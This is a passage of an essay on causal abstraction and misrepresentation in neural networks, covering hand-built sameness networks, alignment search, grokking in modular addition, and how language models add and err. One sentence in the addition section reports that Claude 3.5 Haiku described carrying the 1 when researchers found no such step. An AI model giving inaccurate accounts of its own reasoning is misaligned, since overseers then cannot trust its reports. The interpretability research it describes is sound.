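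### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network whose weights they chose themselves. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit replaces negative totals with zero. The units of the first hidden layer compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃. At most one of the first two is positive, so together they add up to the size of the difference within the first pair, a = |x₁ − x₂|. The other two add up to b = |x₃ − x₄|. The second hidden layer computes a − b, b − a, a and b, and the output is

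y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b)

If y is 0, the answer is "same relation", and if y is positive, the answer is "not the same relation".

The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, which must be a sign error. The network gives the right answer for all sixteen possible inputs with −0.99, but with +0.99, y would be 1.98 whenever both pairs differ, making four of the answers wrong. The output formula for a larger sameness network in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* also subtracts the corresponding terms. The first four rows of this table cover every combination of matching and differing pairs.

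| Input | a | b | Second hidden layer | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | same relation |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | not the same |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | not the same |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | same relation |
| (1, 0, 0.004, 0) | 1 | 0.004 | 0.996, 0, 1, 0.004 | 0.00204 | not the same |

The circuit is a constructive abstraction of this network. B₁ corresponds to the first two units of the first hidden layer and is 1 when they are equal. B₂ corresponds to the other two units in the same way, and the second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit. With (0, 0, 1, 0) as the base input and (1, 0, 1, 1) as the source, copying the first two units from the source changes a from 0 to 1 while b remains 1, so the answer becomes "same relation". In the circuit, the same swap changes B₁ from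 1 to 0 while B₂ remains 0, so C becomes 1. Every other swap also produces one of the four combinations in the table, because the later layers depend only on a and b.

The match holds only for values that some input produces. If someone held the first two units at 5 each, they would be equal, so B₁ should be 1. But a would be 10, and the later layers would respond as they do to a pair that differs. Constructive abstraction allows this mismatch because its translations may leave out values that no input produces.

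### An input that is neither 0 nor 1

Geiger and colleagues use the network to compare 0s and 1s, but its units accept any numbers. In the last row of the table, for example, the input is (1, 0, 0.004, 0) and the output is 0.996 − 0.99 − 0.00396, or 0.00204. This is positive, so the answer is "not the same relation". But 1 differs from 0 and 0.004 differs from 0, so the relation is the same.

On one view, the network carries out the circuit's algorithm but has made an error on an unusual input. It is less clear where the error lies. The two units for B₂ hold 0.004 and 0, which are unequal, so under the paper's translation they correctly represent the second pair as different. But the later layers respond as they would to a matching pair. Someone who thinks, like Millikan, that a state's content depends on what uses it might conclude that the two units misrepresented the pair.

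Another verdict is that the network correctly ran a slightly different algorithm. If a is the larger difference, then y is positive when 0.01a is greater than 1.99b, that is, when a is more than 199 times b. The network therefore follows an exact rule on every input. It answers "same relation" unless the difference within one pair is more than 199 times the difference within the other. Here one difference is 250 times the other, so the rule requires the answer "not the same relation".

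One could also hold that the circuit does not apply to this input. Its variables can only be 0 or 1, so it does not specify an output for 0.004, and the network has not departed from it. One could extend the circuit by counting values close to 0 as 0, as Piccinini does with voltages. The second pair would then match, and the network's answer would be correct. But the network would then be wrong about the input (0.004, 0, 0, 0), for which it outputs 0.00004 and answers "not the same relation", although all four inputs would count as 0.

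### Preferring a less accurate algorithm

Geiger and colleagues raise the problem in a general form by imagining a network that the circuit fits almost perfectly. One non-matching pair of inputs puts the rest of the network into the state that normally follows a matching pair, and the network gives the wrong label. An amended circuit that treats this one pair as an exception fits exactly, so on their theory the network, strictly speaking, implements the amended circuit. By that circuit's standard no state was wrong, although we would naturally say that the network misrepresented the pair as matching.

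This is the disjunction problem applied to algorithms instead of contents. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a state between input and output can misrepresent only if there can be reason to prefer a less accurate abstraction to an exact one. If, as Harding requires, a representation must be able to be wrong, then without such a reason these states would not represent anything at all.

Part of the problem is deciding when an inexact algorithm fits well enough. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* defines approximate abstraction using a measure of similarity between states, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the results, such as an average. An algorithm fits if the summary passes a chosen cut-off. In one example, a model adds whole numbers while a simpler one adds only multiples of ten. If each number is rounded down to a multiple of ten before the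 simpler model adds it, and the first model's sum is rounded down the same way, the results differ by 10 whenever the last digits produce a carry. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the average difference is 4.5.

How closely the network matches the circuit depends on which inputs one expects. The hand-built network agrees with the circuit on every input made of 0s and 1s. If the four numbers are instead drawn at random between 0 and 1, the two numbers in each pair will almost always differ, and the network will wrongly answer "not the same relation" about once in 150 times. If the inputs are only pairs of unequal numbers where one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's, the network will be wrong every time.

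A cut-off also doesn't explain why departures from the algorithm should count as mistakes. The ideal gas law describes many real gases well, and physicists often prefer it to more accurate equations, but a gas that departs from it has not made an error.

Geiger and colleagues suggest several reasons for giving the less accurate algorithm priority. One is that if the larger system treats a response as an error and adjusts, the circuit may serve as an ideal towards which the network moves, as in Buckner's theory. In the hand-built network, for example, if a trainer penalised the answer to (1, 0, 0.004, 0), the weights of −0.99 would move towards −1. At −0.999, the network would answer this input correctly, because it would tolerate one difference being up to 1,999 times as large as the other. Each such step would bring the network closer to the circuit, but it could never match the circuit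 exactly, because at −1, y is 0 for every input and the network always answers "same relation".

Another reason is simplicity, since a circuit with a list of exceptions takes longer to describe than the circuit alone. This favours division over D*, the function that the flawed Pentium computes, because a description of D* must include the wrong cells of the table. Simplicity is a much weaker reason to prefer the sameness circuit, because the rule about 199 takes one sentence and also covers numbers to which the circuit does not apply.

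Simpler algorithms may also predict new cases better. Researchers see only a sample of what a network does, and an algorithm adjusted to fit every oddity in that sample may fail on the next input. This is a good reason to prefer the circuit when the exact alternative is a patchwork of such adjustments, but in the hand-built network the exact alternative predicts every output.

Simplicity and prediction help an observer choose between descriptions, as they do for gases, but they do not make the chosen description a standard that the system should meet. Correction comes closer, because something other than the observer treats the output as wrong. Nothing corrects the hand-built network, so anyone who calls its answer an error has to appeal to what its makers wanted, and they designed it for 0s and 1s.

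### Rotating the activations of a trained network

According to Geiger and colleagues, ordinary training can produce networks that judge sameness correctly for new objects, provided that each object is coded as a pattern across several inputs. This counters the claim that only a symbolic system could judge sameness, but it doesn't show whether training has produced the circuit that psychologists had in mind.

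*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports a search for the circuit inside such a network. The researchers found no direct match between groups of units and the circuit's variables. They found one only after rotating the activation space, which means describing the activations along new axes that each combine several units.

A small example from *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* shows why this can be necessary. Two inputs, each 0 or 1, feed two units that mix them as if someone had turned the axes of a graph by 20 degrees:

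y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and an experimenter wants to copy x₁ alone from the source. The output should change from 0 to 1. The units hold 0.34 and 0.94 on the base input, and 0.94 and −0.34 on the source. Copying y₁ gives 0.94 and 0.94, which no input produces, and the output stays at 0. If the experimenter instead turns the axes back, copies the first coordinate and turns them again, the units hold 1.28 and 0.60. These are the values for the input (1, 1), and the output is 1. A direction across both units therefore stands for x₁ alone, though neither unit does.

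In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which the 2023 paper introduced, finds one by training. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until swaps along the new axes change the output as the algorithm predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as a set of separate subspaces, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus another for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

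The search found perfect alignments for simple equality. It could not break the state for equality down into representations of the two objects, so the network seemed to have a state that meant "these match" without recording what matched. A network trained on entailment between words, such as whether being a puppy implies being a dog, looked similar at first, but its state for entailment consisted of representations of the individual words. A network can therefore fit an algorithm well at one level and be organised differently below it.

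Geiger and colleagues build their theory of implementation on these results. They define a translation as a re-description of a system's variables in which each complete state in the old description corresponds to exactly one in the new. Under their principle of "no computation without abstraction", a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system under some translation. They first present this as a necessary condition and later say they are inclined to accept it as an analysis of implementation.

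Rotations are mild re-descriptions, but the principle permits any re-description. The paper uses another circuit to show how permissive this is. The circuit compares the first pair to get D₁. It then computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four inputs and outputs it without using D₁. But comparing D₁ with D₂ reveals whether the second pair matches. For example, if the first pair differs and both pairs have the same relation, the second pair must differ too. One can therefore define B₁ as D₁ and B₂ as the result of comparing D₁ with D₂, and recover the original three-gate circuit.

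Interventions on this circuit are strange. Holding D₁ at 1 has no effect on the answer. To set B₁ to 1, one must hold D₁ at 1 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that compares only the second pair. An experimenter who does that seems to be building the three-gate circuit rather than finding it. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this worry but trace it to intuitions about good explanation. They hold that the circuit does implement the algorithm, though citing the algorithm may not explain much. They also accept that the content "the two shapes are the same" is carried by a way of operating on the circuit, rather than by a part of it or a set of activation patterns.

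### Every algorithm in every network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how far this generosity extends. Their theorem concerns any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. If the re-descriptions can be as complicated as one likes, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under interchange interventions. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

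- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- From every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

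The proof constructs the re-description one layer at a time. Because the inputs can be listed, so can the activation patterns in a layer, but there are too many real numbers to list. One can therefore choose new coordinates that each take a different value for every pattern, so that any single coordinate identifies the whole input. To fit the sameness circuit, one labels two of these coordinates B₁ and B₂ and reads off the value each should have for the input it identifies.

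Swaps are harder, because after a swap some coordinates identify one input and others identify another. Such a combination never occurs when the network runs undisturbed, so the re-description can assign it any unused pattern of activations. Whoever builds the map works out what the circuit would answer after the swap, then assigns a pattern from which the remaining layers produce that answer. The map gives the right result for every swap because its builder wrote the circuit's answers into it. Putnam also chose his grouping of the rock's states to fit the computation, but he had no interventions to satisfy, whereas Sutter and colleagues' map satisfies them all.

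The theorem does not apply to the hand-built network because that network loses information. Its first layer responds in the same way to two 0s as to two 1s, so no re-description of that layer could recover whether the first pair was two 0s or two 1s. An algorithm that copies the first object and compares it later therefore cannot fit there. Trained networks may not lose information in this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely lose no information before training, if one ignores rounding. They also observed no collisions between inputs in their own sameness networks, where the hidden layers still seemed to contain the identity of the first object. The failure to break the state for equality into its objects is therefore less telling, since the information may be present in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

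Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be found in practice, since a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it. They trained small networks to judge sameness, with over 99% accuracy, and tested three algorithms, which were judging both pairs separately, judging only the left pair separately, and copying the first object. With rotation-like maps, the algorithms that judge pairs fitted well in the earlier layers but much worse in the third, as in the original experiments. With flexible non-linear maps, they fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The location of the variables therefore depended on the kind of map, though it had looked like a fact about the network. Even on a network with random weights, the algorithm that judges both pairs reached over 80%.

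Only the algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small to fit it. Geiger and colleagues write that reversible networks could not learn the maps that exist according to the theorem, but this is true of only one of the three algorithms.

Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with language models. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second at the start, and it outputs the other name. They looked for this algorithm in Pythia, a family of openly available models. They could align it even with the models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, and the alignment was perfect for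 untrained models of every size.

These models did not meet the theorem's assumption that the network gives the right answers. The maps evidently did some of the computation. If an untrained network can count as implementing an algorithm for a task it cannot perform, then we learn very little from being told that a network implements an algorithm, and a departure from the algorithm is hardly evidence of a fault in the network.

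### Which re-descriptions to allow

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because units work with weighted sums, and so the next layer can readily use any information that a weighted sum can extract. Sutter and colleagues also followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model through training. The model began to master the task at around step 3,000. A complex non-linear map fitted almost perfectly at every step, including the start, while the fit of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

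They are drawn to linear maps for this reason but admit that they cannot formally justify the intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task. Some networks also store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that record which symbol occurred in the direction of an activation pattern and its position in the pattern's size. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which a variable of an algorithm has been found in non-linear form, but most searches used only linear maps and so could not have found one. Allowing only linear maps may miss what a network does, while allowing any map makes the analysis uninformative. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

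Another remedy is to determine what the network's states represent independently of the algorithm, as Shagrir and Rescorla might. Requiring a state to represent sameness before it can count as B₂ would rule out most of the made-to-order maps. Geiger and colleagues cannot easily adopt this remedy, because on their account the states between input and output get their content from their place in the algorithm. A theory that bases content on training could adopt it, if training favoured the state because it tracked sameness.

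Geiger and colleagues mostly accept the theorem. They argue that if the aim is to control one network on a fixed range of inputs, a map that predicts the effect of every intervention is enough, however contrived it looks. But researchers nearly always want to know what a system will do in cases they have not seen. If a child judges shapes and faces correctly by using the three-gate algorithm, she should also judge shapes and arrows correctly as soon as she can tell up from down, because the new pair only has to reach whatever plays the part of B₂. A map built to fit a fixed set of inputs supports no such prediction, because its maker had to specify each answer separately.

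Some evidence supports this reply. Sutter and colleagues' language-model maps fit poorly when tested on sentences with names that had not appeared in the maps' training. Geiger and colleagues report that Huang and others, using linear maps, found in 2025 that locating an algorithm's variables helps to predict how a model handles variants of a task. In one task, the model must judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant gives the price in Turkish lira. The models tended to succeed when they had matched the new input to the algorithm they already used.

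Generalisation may still not single out one algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think that an explanation of a network should explain how it generalises. They require the explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer as well as its outputs, and they argue that there is one ideal explanation for it to match. But a circuit of 0s and 1s can match real-valued activations only through some map between the two, so applying the requirement means first deciding which maps to allow. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They compare it to an organism, which biologists study as molecules, cells or organs depending on what they want to know, and they interpret causal abstraction in the same way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) gives this view some support. Sutter and colleagues summarise it as finding that several algorithms can fit one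 network, and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it.

This pluralism complicates questions about error. Someone who uses the hand-built network to compare measurements will count its answer to (1, 0, 0.004, 0) as a mistake, but someone who uses it to compare bits may not. Generalisation narrows the choice, but it also limits which failures can be errors. Geiger and colleagues say that if the child failed with arrows, we would conclude that her internal state had never represented sameness in general, only sameness of faces or something equally narrow. An occasional failure can count as a mistake in carrying out an algorithm, but sufficiently frequent or systematic failures are evidence that the system was using a different algorithm all along.

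## Networks that add, and their wrong answers

When a network adds wrongly, the size of the error is a clue to what happened inside it. The sum can be off by one, by ten or by an amount that fits no pattern, whereas a network that judges sameness can give only one wrong answer to each question. Several research groups have also worked out, in some detail, how particular networks add.

### Addition as rotation

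In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that adds modulo 113. This is addition on a dial numbered 0 to 112, where the number after 112 is 0. For example, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose steeply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

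The trained network adds by turning numbers into angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the angle for the number a is wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network's first weights convert a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and do the same for b. The middle layers then combine these according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

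sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The results are the coordinates of a's point rotated by b's angle. The last weights then give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, eight steps round the dial make 112/113 of a full turn, so for 55 + 71 the wrong answers 5 and 21 each score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, 13. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, while the two wrong answers score only 1.4 each.

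Much of the evidence for this account comes from the weights. The last weights reduce almost entirely to ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. For the cosine at frequency 14, the middle layer supplies roughly 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), which is nearly a multiple of cos(w(a+b)). Of the layer's 512 units, 433 respond mainly to a single frequency.

When Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five frequencies from the network's output, the loss became much worse, but removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. So the network does slightly better without the parts that the trigonometric account leaves out. The worry about made-to-order maps mostly doesn't apply to this account, because sines and cosines are a standard set of coordinates. The researchers chose which frequencies to keep, but they did not write any answers into the map.

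### A network halfway through training

Nanda and colleagues used two measures at earlier stages of training to find out when this method developed. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, and excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five are removed. Removing them should disrupt answers that depend on the trigonometric method but not memorised ones.

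In the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss falls with ordinary training loss, so the network is memorising without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the loss hardly changes on either the training pairs or the others. But restricted loss begins to fall and excluded loss rises, which means the training answers increasingly depend on the five frequencies. The memorised parts disappear and the answers to new pairs become correct only later, between about pass 9,400 and pass 14,000.

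At pass 1,000, then, the network is a good lookup table. It still outputs a number when given an unfamiliar pair, whereas a printed table would have no entry. But the network doesn't produce that number by adding, so a wrong answer is not a mistake in addition.

By pass 5,000 there is more reason to say the network is adding badly. It has a partly built adder, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the general method before grokking as heavily hampered by noise from the memorised one. This noise is something like the burst of interference that makes a sound AND gate give a wrong output, but it comes from the network's own weights, so it spoils the same sums every time. The adder is also unfinished, since restricted loss keeps falling long afterwards. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking as a transition from rote memorisation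 to principled understanding, which fits the start and end of the process better than the middle.

One might object that this diagnosis relies on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. If training had ended at pass 5,000, nobody would have known which frequencies to look for. This would make no difference to Tucker's account, because the half-built adder would be part of the network's organisation whether or not anyone could recognise it. Buckner's theory depends on what learning is tending towards, so it can explain more about a network that is still in training than about one whose training has stopped.

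It is less obvious what makes the answers to new pairs wrong. The loss measures errors only on the training pairs, where the table and the adder agree. Training still favours the adder because of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. This favours whichever solution needs smaller weights, whether or not it answers new pairs correctly. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure.

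Grokking can also run in reverse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an explanation of grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one, and this explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking". A memorised table with few enough entries needs smaller weights than the adder, so a network that has learned to add can return to memorising if it trains further on a much smaller set of pairs. Its answers to other pairs get worse, although it has improved by the standard of its new training. As with the one-unit network that was meant to add, only the engineers' intention makes those answers wrong.

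### The same sums by a different method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They call the rotation method the Clock because it is like counting forward around a clock face. They found that some networks use another method, which they call the Pizza.

On a twelve-hour clock, for example, the Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 1 and 3, this point is in the direction of 2 from the centre. For 7 and 9, which also add up to 4 on a clock, it is in the direction of 8. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its halfway point on the line through 2 and 8, and each other sum has its own line, so finding the line gives the answer. The method fails for numbers opposite each other. The halfway point of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is that of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10.

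The scores reflect this weakness. For a candidate answer c, the two methods give

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are nearly opposite, the extra factor is close to zero, so the right answer barely outscores the others. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

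Which method a network learns depends partly on attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position in the input draws on the others. The Clock must multiply values derived from the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary units can easily produce. When the researchers varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from one method to the other. But only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles, so many used neither method in its pure form.

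Clock and Pizza networks can compute the same function, getting every sum right, but the difference between their methods matters when something goes wrong. Reduced to one circle, the Pizza network got only 32.8% of sums right, and it got none right when the two numbers were certain distances apart. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on that distance. The intact Pizza network avoids these failures by using several circles at once, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. If a Pizza network lost some of its circles, the remaining ones could therefore produce a wrong sum while still following their method correctly, because the method needs the missing circles for some pairs.

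### Three accounts of addition in language models

Engineers can also train networks to add ordinary numbers. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately, worked out its method, and copied its weights into a larger network. After they trained the larger network on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition, it did both accurately and used the copied parts for both. General language models learn addition while learning to predict text, and researchers agree less about what these models learn.

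In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues report that language models learn a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic rather than an algorithm or a memorised table. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the smaller Llama, they identified the parts that matter by replacing activations with those from a different problem. These parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance, and in the later layers about 200 units per layer were enough. Many of these units respond to simple patterns, such as the first number being even. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range, including the correct answer to 226 − 68. The researchers could match 91% of the important units to a rule of this kind.

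To test whether the model uses these rules, they disabled all the units belonging to one rule at a time. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell by less on other problems. They also looked at earlier stages of Pythia's training and found that the model used heuristics as soon as it was any good at arithmetic. They saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, so they found nothing like grokking.

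In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that language models add using a form of the Clock. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0%. GPT-J dates from 2021, and these figures don't show how well current models add.

The researchers found that the models store each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add 36 and 59, a model would add their positions on each circle, without carrying. On the circle of 10, six tenths of a turn plus nine tenths is one and a half turns, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle of 100, the total is 95 hundredths of a turn.

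In GPT-J, attention brings the two helices together, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The ordinary units of layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's state for a number with the point their formula predicted, which preserved most of the state's effect on the answer. Deleting the helix did about as much damage as deleting the whole state.

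In the third account, language models add along approximate and exact paths in parallel. Researchers at Anthropic traced the sum 36 + 59 through the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to one for a sum near 92. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to one for a sum ending in 5. The model outputs 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model output 98 instead, which kept the approximate size but changed the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, but the researchers found no such step.

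The three accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nikankin and colleagues count a unit that responds to sums ending in 5 as a heuristic, but the same unit could be reading the circle of 10. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important units with waves fitted to a, b and a + b, the model kept about 75% of its performance. Rules that do not repeat, such as the one for answers between 150 and 180, could account for some of the rest. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that the Clock may be one of several methods, especially in Llama, where their fit was weaker. They could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, so they have shown how the model stores the numbers and their sum, but not that it computes the sum by trigonometry.

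The remaining disagreement matters for how to understand errors. If a model runs the Clock, its method gives the right sum when nothing interferes, so a wrong answer departs from that method. With a bag of heuristics, a wrong number can get the highest score even when every rule applies as it always does. As with the sameness network, one has to choose between a neat algorithm that fits approximately and an untidy one that fits better.

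### Where the wrong sums come from

GPT-J gets 19.5% of the sums wrong. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are exactly ten too low and 27.9% are exactly ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered two explanations: the model fails to carry while building the helix for the sum, or it misreads the finished helix. If carrying were the problem, answers that are ten too low should be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more. They found no significant difference and rejected the first explanation.

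The shape of the helix makes the second explanation plausible. The numbers 85, 95 and 105 have the same positions on the circles of 2, 5 and 10, and on the circle of 100 each is only a tenth of a turn from the next. If the four circles counted equally and scored answers as in the small Clock network, 95, the right answer to 36 + 59, would get 4, while 85 and 105 would get 3.81 and 94 only 1.12. A little noise could then easily make the answer wrong by ten, but rarely by one. GPT-J's actual scores do rise and fall every ten numbers. They also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high.

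This suggests that the model adds correctly and then reads out the result incorrectly, but the evidence is indirect. The periodic scores show why errors of ten are likely, but they don't show that the helix was correct when the answer was wrong. The replacement experiments don't show this either, because Kantamneni and Tegmark ran them only on sums that the model gets right. Nikankin and colleagues likewise used only correctly answered problems to find the parts that matter, so both groups' evidence about method comes mainly from correct answers.

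Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant units on average, so the model did not lack rules for them. But together those units raised the score of the correct answer slightly less than the relevant units did for the problems it got right. Some units also fail to respond when they should. A unit for even numbers might respond to most of them but not to 226. This is a small instance of the disjunction problem, because the unit could be a faulty one for even numbers or a sound one for just the numbers it responds to.

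### Correct answers behind wrong outputs

If a model adds correctly but misreads the result, the correct sum should be present inside it even when the output is wrong. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) looked for that sum in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They gave the model 800 addition problems with three-digit numbers, chosen so that it got the first digit of the answer right in half and wrong in half. They then trained probes on the model's activations at the equals sign, some to predict the digit the model was about to output and others to predict the correct digit.

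In the last few layers, both kinds of probe were right more than 90% of the time. A probe for the correct digit that just copied the model's output would have been right only half the time. To exceed 90%, the actual probe must have found the correct digit in at least about four fifths of the sums that the model got wrong. By comparing the two probes' predictions, the researchers could tell with over 90% accuracy whether the model was about to make a mistake.

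The probes might have done the addition themselves, since the activations also carry information about the two numbers being added. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5. These recovered most digits of the two numbers almost perfectly, but the correct sum became readable only in much later layers. This suggests that the model contributes something between those layers, but it doesn't show that the model finishes the sum. One of the successful probes reads an angle, and as the Pizza method shows, the average of two points on a circle already has a direction that depends on their sum. In principle, a simple probe could therefore complete a calculation that the model had only begun. The researchers conclude only that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the answer.

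A probe also cannot show that the correct digit is the one the model was supposed to output. If someone relabelled the probe's training data so that every correct digit went up by one, with 9 becoming 0, a probe that chooses among ten digits would learn the new labels just as well, because it only has to tell ten groups of activations apart. The activations can be said to contain the correct digit for "a + b" and equally the relabelled one. The experimenter picks the first because the problem was to add, much as Kripke thought that only a designer's intentions could settle which function a machine was built to compute.

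Harding's test for misrepresentation, which here would mean pushing the activations towards the correct digit, would provide stronger evidence than a probe. If an experimenter writes the correct digit into the model and the model outputs it, the later layers can evidently use that information, but the digit may have come from the experimenter. A better test would strengthen a signal already in the model, using the same procedure for every problem and without consulting the correct answer. If this fixed the wrong sums and left the correct ones unchanged, the model very probably had the answer and failed to use it.

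Sun and colleagues tried a different kind of repair, on word problems that the model solved in steps. When a probe flagged a step as probably wrong, they added a remark that the step looked suspicious and had the model redo it. With the best wording, this corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps that the probe had caught (11.8%) and spoiled none of the 22 correct steps that it had flagged by mistake. These results don't establish whether the right answers were already present in the model when it made the errors. A second attempt uses the same weights, so it may go wrong in the same way even if the right answer was present. The remark also changes the input, so a corrected step may come from a new calculation.

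If a model's wrong sums are failed executions of addition, the parts that produce its right answers should also be active when it gets a sum wrong, and they should compute a correct sum that later parts fail to pass on. If the model instead computes a different function, those parts should produce the wrong answer when working as usual, and there should be no correct sum for a repair to recover. The results for Gemma lean towards the first description, but only to the extent that having partial information about a sum counts as adding.

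Both descriptions would be partly true even if there were clear evidence of a lost answer. A misreading that results from the slope and spacing of GPT-J's scores is built into its weights, so it recurs whenever someone enters the same sum in the same way. The model's learned function includes the wrong answer, just as D* includes the Pentium's wrong quotients. One can still say that the later layers fail, but only by judging them by their role in adding, as one might judge the Pentium's table by its role in dividing.

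It is also less clear that a language model is supposed to add than that a Pentium is supposed to divide. Kantamneni and Tegmark at first gave their models only the problem, such as "36+59=", and got significantly worse results than when they added instructions. They told GPT-J and Pythia to output only a number, and they told Llama that what followed was a correct addition problem. A model trained to predict text has not necessarily failed if it continues "36+59=" with something other than 95, since the string might come from a text in which 95 does not follow. The instructions make it much clearer that the user wants the sum, and they change the model's output without changing its weights.

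## Classifiers and agents that learn an unintended function

When GPT-J outputs a sum that is ten too low, there is some reason to say that it was adding and that a later step went wrong. In other trained systems, the hardware works, the program runs as written, and the network applies the rule it learned, but that rule is not the one its makers intended.

### A snow detector made on purpose

The best-known example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, chose the twenty training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They made the classifier bad on purpose to find out whether people could detect what was wrong with it. Buda and colleagues mistakenly describe the snow behind the wolves as an accident of the data.

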